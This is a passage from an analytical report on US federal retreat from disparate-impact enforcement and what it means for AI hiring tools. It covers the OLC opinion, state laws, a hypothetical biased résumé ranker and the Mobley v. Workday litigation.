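Civil rights and worker advocates objected. Olga Akselrod of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cullen that the removal would create uncertainty and legal risk for employers and worsen existing harms to workers. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to represent employers, said that businesses rely on informal guidance where courts have not yet ruled, and weren't used to such "whiplash". The harm to workers is more plausible than the harm to large companies, whose lawyers have read the documents and kept copies. A rejected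 applicant with a disability is much less likely to know that they can ask for a different test.

Hardly anyone outside the government seems to have publicly praised the removal itself. The White House had called Biden's order "onerous and unnecessary government control", and some employers' lawyers share its dislike of regulation. A year after the removal, Bradford Kelley, a Littler lawyer and former EEOC official, testified to a House subcommittee that AI "is empowering workers in meaningful ways" (Kelley (2026)), but he was defending the technology, not commenting on the removal.

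### State rules on AI in hiring

Several of these lawyers predicted that states would fill the gap, and some states had already started. The National Law Review described their rules as of March 2026:

- **California:** Since October 2025, employers may not use automated tools that discriminate, whether by disparate treatment or disparate impact. Vendors can be liable as employers' agents, and evidence of bias testing is relevant to a claim.
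- **Illinois:** Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and they must tell applicants and employees when they use it.
- **Colorado:** A law then due to take effect on June 30, 2026, after one delay, would require employers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments.
- **Texas:** Since January 2026, state law has prohibited using AI with the intent to discriminate. A disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent.

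Local rules on AI hiring tools do little without enforcement. New York City has required bias audits of these tools since July 2023, but the state comptroller found that the city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. The comptroller's auditors checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the department had missed.

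## The end of disparate-impact enforcement and its effect on AI hiring cases

On April 23, 2025, three months after the EEOC took down its AI documents, Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and told agencies to give low priority to such cases, including those under Title VII, as Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*. The order's objection, which the Justice Department later repeated, was that the doctrine can create "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination when groups have different outcomes. That objection overstates the law, because an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that its test is job-related.

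On May 20, 2025, Lucas announced that, because of the order, the agency would not investigate or sue over neutral practices with unequal outcomes. Seyfarth Shaw expected the agency to have more difficulty challenging algorithmic hiring because it could no longer rely mainly on statistical disparities. The EEOC also dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and stopped funding state agencies' work on similar claims, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

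### The closing of workers' charges

On September 15, 2025, the EEOC told its field offices in a memo to close every pending charge "premised solely on disparate impact liability" by the end of the month, with limited exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Staff had until October 31 to send each worker a right-to-sue letter, which gives the worker 90 days to sue. If a charge also alleged disparate treatment, staff could continue with that part only. The commission had no quorum then, so it could not have voted on the memo.

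The memo covered age charges as well as Title VII charges. A worker whose charge the agency closes can still sue, but loses the free investigation and its access to other applicants' results. A private plaintiff must find a lawyer, and usually survive a motion to dismiss, before demanding those records.

Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver, challenged the memo in court. She had filed a charge in 2023 alleging that Amazon denied drivers bathroom breaks and that this harmed women more than men. The EEOC interviewed her in January 2025 and dismissed the charge that September. Her lawyers at Public Justice, a legal advocacy group, argued that the law requires the agency to investigate every charge within its jurisdiction and that the memo was in effect a secret rule. Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed the suit on November 25 because Cross had not shown an injury that a court could remedy, according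 to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker’s Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025). Because he ruled on standing, he did not decide whether the memo was lawful.

### The OLC opinion

On February 2, 2026, Lucas asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which gives legal opinions to federal agencies, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. OLC's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9, concluded that they were not. Lucas welcomed the opinion, saying it would "provide clarity regarding the Constitutional limits of disparate impact".

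OLC argued that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal outcomes, and that the government may neither discriminate by race nor pressure private employers to do so. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. If unequal effects alone can make an employer liable, and defending a requirement is expensive and uncertain, the employer's safest course is to adjust the results by race. OLC concluded that the EEOC's approach pushes employers into the discrimination that Title VII forbids.

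Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The court held that this was illegal discrimination because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. *Ricci* shows that the pressure is real, but also that employers who give in to it too easily are already liable under Title VII. The court expressly left the constitutional question open.

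OLC did not declare the statute void. It read disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, so that liability arises only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. This required three narrower tests:

1. **Job-relatedness:** The employer needs to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school diplomas are presumptively job-related.
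2. **Causation:** The complainant must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
3. **Alternatives:** The complainant must prove that another practice would have less disparate impact and be equally effective, taking account of cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment stands.

The first test is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because it would probably have allowed the diploma and test requirements that the Supreme Court ruled against. OLC responds that Duke Power may well have intended to discriminate, since it introduced the test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court's ruling did not depend on intent.

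Under section 703(k), a complainant needs an alternative practice only if the employer has first justified its own. OLC's third test requires an alternative before any employer can be liable.

The opinion creates a problem for anyone trying to fix a biased model. OLC wrote that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if an employer makes it for "the purpose of altering racial balance". Read literally, this raises the same conflict as Lucas's view on tiebreakers, because an employer could be liable either for choosing the less biased of two equally accurate models or for refusing it. OLC doesn't explain how to avoid liability in both cases. The Supreme Court was more permissive in *Ricci*, where it said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it fairly for all groups.

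Epstein Becker Green said that the opinion binds only the EEOC and that no court had yet considered the narrower tests. Judges can still apply the older test, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. But in *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*, CBS News expected the opinion to make it harder for workers to succeed with charges at the EEOC.

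OLC expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion because the Constitution gives age much weaker protection than race. The part of the September 2025 memo that closed age charges therefore rests on the executive order alone.

### A résumé ranker under the two tests

Suppose a company hires people to give technical support by phone. It trains a résumé ranker on its past hires, most of whom were men. The software doesn't take an applicant's sex as an input, but it learns to give extra points for having worked as a field technician, a job that few women in the area have held. Of 400 men and 400 women who apply, it passes 140 men and 60 women to the recruiters. The selection rates are 35% for men and 15% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

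Under the older test, a rejected woman can point to the ranker as the practice and the gap as its effect. The company then has to prove that the rankings are job-related. It would probably lose, because it knows only that high-ranked applicants resemble the people it hired before, which is not evidence that they do the work better.

If the company did have a study showing that the rankings predict performance, she could offer an alternative. For example, a version without the field-technician points might pass 110 men and 90 women and predict good performance with 79% accuracy instead of 80%. She could reasonably argue that this version serves the company's purpose, although a judge might want it to be equally accurate.

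Under OLC's tests, she would almost certainly lose. The company could first argue that the gap comes from the local labor market, where few women become field technicians. If that failed, it could say that people who have repaired equipment understand customers' problems better. That is plausible, so the company wouldn't need a study to support it. The alternative wouldn't help her either, because it is slightly less accurate.

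A ranker that gave points for a first name would still fail OLC's tests, because a first name has no plausible link to the work. If the company learned the effect of the field-technician points and kept them in order to hire fewer women, that would be disparate treatment, and OLC still accepts statistics as evidence of it.

The EEOC's best-known case about hiring software was a disparate-treatment case. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. An applicant noticed after reapplying with a later birth date and getting an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 and denied wrongdoing. The EEOC could still bring that case under Lucas's policy, because the alleged rule used age directly. The agency has given up cases like the one about field-technician points, which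 are much harder to detect.

Seyfarth Shaw wrote that the EEOC had never filed a lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, even before the executive order. The firm presumably did not count the iTutorGroup case because it involved a fixed age cutoff, which does not require machine learning. By that count, Lucas ended a kind of AI enforcement that the EEOC had prepared for but not yet taken to court.

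### The Uniform Guidelines and demographic reports

OLC also attacked the Uniform Guidelines, under which an employer whose test has a disparate impact generally has to validate it with a study. For one common kind of study, OLC counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements. It called the system unlawful and too burdensome.

Federal agencies soon began acting on the opinion. On June 29, 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). On July 31, the federal personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules, although agencies must still use job-related selection methods, according to NT Lakis's *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring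 regulations*. In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

By October the EEOC had also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. As of early December the EEOC does not seem to have published the rule. The withdrawal would cover only the EEOC's own use of the guidelines, so other agencies could continue to apply them.

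Withdrawal would leave section 703(k) intact, but it might reduce testing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in 2023 that vendors check only for what they think the guidelines require. If he is right, some may now check for less.

On July 21, 2026, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the main source of demographic data on private employers. Since 1966 it has required companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to report each year how many workers of each sex, race and ethnicity they have in ten job categories. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the agency called the data unnecessary for enforcement and not worth the burden. Lucas said the requirement "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination" to diversify their staff.

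Civil rights groups and former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The agency has used the reports to set priorities and inform some investigations, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The reports count employees, not applicants, so they cannot show that a ranker rejects women, but a company that employs far fewer women than similar companies is a sensible place to look. Without the reports, the agency would depend more on charges, and few applicants know enough about the software that rejected them to file one.

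### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday shows how much private plaintiffs can do without the EEOC. In July 2024, three months after the EEOC filed a brief supporting him, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. She rejected the theory, which Lucas had explored in 2023, that Workday is an employment agency. But she accepted that it could be an agent of the employers, because its software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

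Chang argues that this ruling does not depend on the EEOC's views, because Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" and courts can interpret "agent" under ordinary agency law. The argument is persuasive on this point, but no appeals court has yet reviewed the ruling.

On May 16, 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought common evidence could resolve the central question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. More than 15,000 people have joined.

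Lin made several further rulings in 2026:

- **March 6:** She held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She found the EEOC's long-standing interpretation to that effect persuasive, HR Dive (2026) reported. The agency's older views can thus still help plaintiffs after it has stopped enforcing them. She later refused to let Workday appeal this point early.
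- **About June 1:** She ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. This may reassure companies that fear testing their tools, a fear Lucas raised in 2023, but it also keeps what may be the most useful evidence from the plaintiffs.
- **June 22:** She allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a disability claim that the software used signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness. But she dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans, which the plaintiff had added without permission, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

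On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces past bias. Workday disputes this and says its tools evaluate qualifications, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

Workday opposed certification on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, that customers switch on and configure the features themselves, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and had no age data to analyze. Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and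 from nearly 500 that did not.

The last argument is weak, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. The comparison doesn't show whether older applicants fare relatively worse where the features are on, which is the relevant question. The missing age data is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, since they need to show a disparity under the older test too. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If the case reaches Workday's justification for its tools, the company could cite OLC's narrower tests against the race and sex claims, but OLC's opinion would not help it against the age claim.

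### Burrows's criticism and the replies

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) defended disparate-impact law as one of the few legal incentives to make sure hiring software works. She wrote that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain, and that the legal test is whether a tool measures what the job requires. As an example from outside AI, she cited a trucking company that had rejected women because of a test it could not show was related to driving, even though some of them had already done the job successfully. The EEOC obtained a settlement for the women in 2021.

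OLC replies that validation studies are so expensive and complicated that they discourage employers from trying new hiring methods. That is a fair complaint about the Uniform Guidelines, especially for small employers. But market pressure is a poor substitute for some kind of test, because an employer rarely finds out how well the people it rejected would have done.

Burrows also denied that the law forces employers to favor any group, because it protects everyone equally and forbids only unjustified disparities. OLC agrees that the law protects everyone equally, but objects that an employer cannot be sure in advance that a court will accept its justification. Burrows is right that OLC offers little evidence of how often this uncertainty leads employers to make race-based decisions. OLC relies mostly on court opinions and legal scholarship.

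Burrows and OLC also disagree about *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on the Voting Rights Act. Burrows considers it irrelevant because it concerned the deliberate drawing of a majority-minority district. OLC uses it as a model because the justices limited the Act's ban on discriminatory results to cases that strongly suggest intent. The analogy is reasonable, but the justices were interpreting a different statute, and only a court can extend that reading to Title VII.

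Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's remaining Democrat, opposed the agency's new enforcement plan in June 2026, warning that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". The plan puts disparate treatment first on the grounds that intentional discrimination is inherently "more egregious", according to Epstein Becker Green. That may be true of the employer's conduct, but a faulty ranking tool can harm more people than a biased recruiter because it can reject applicants at every company that uses it.
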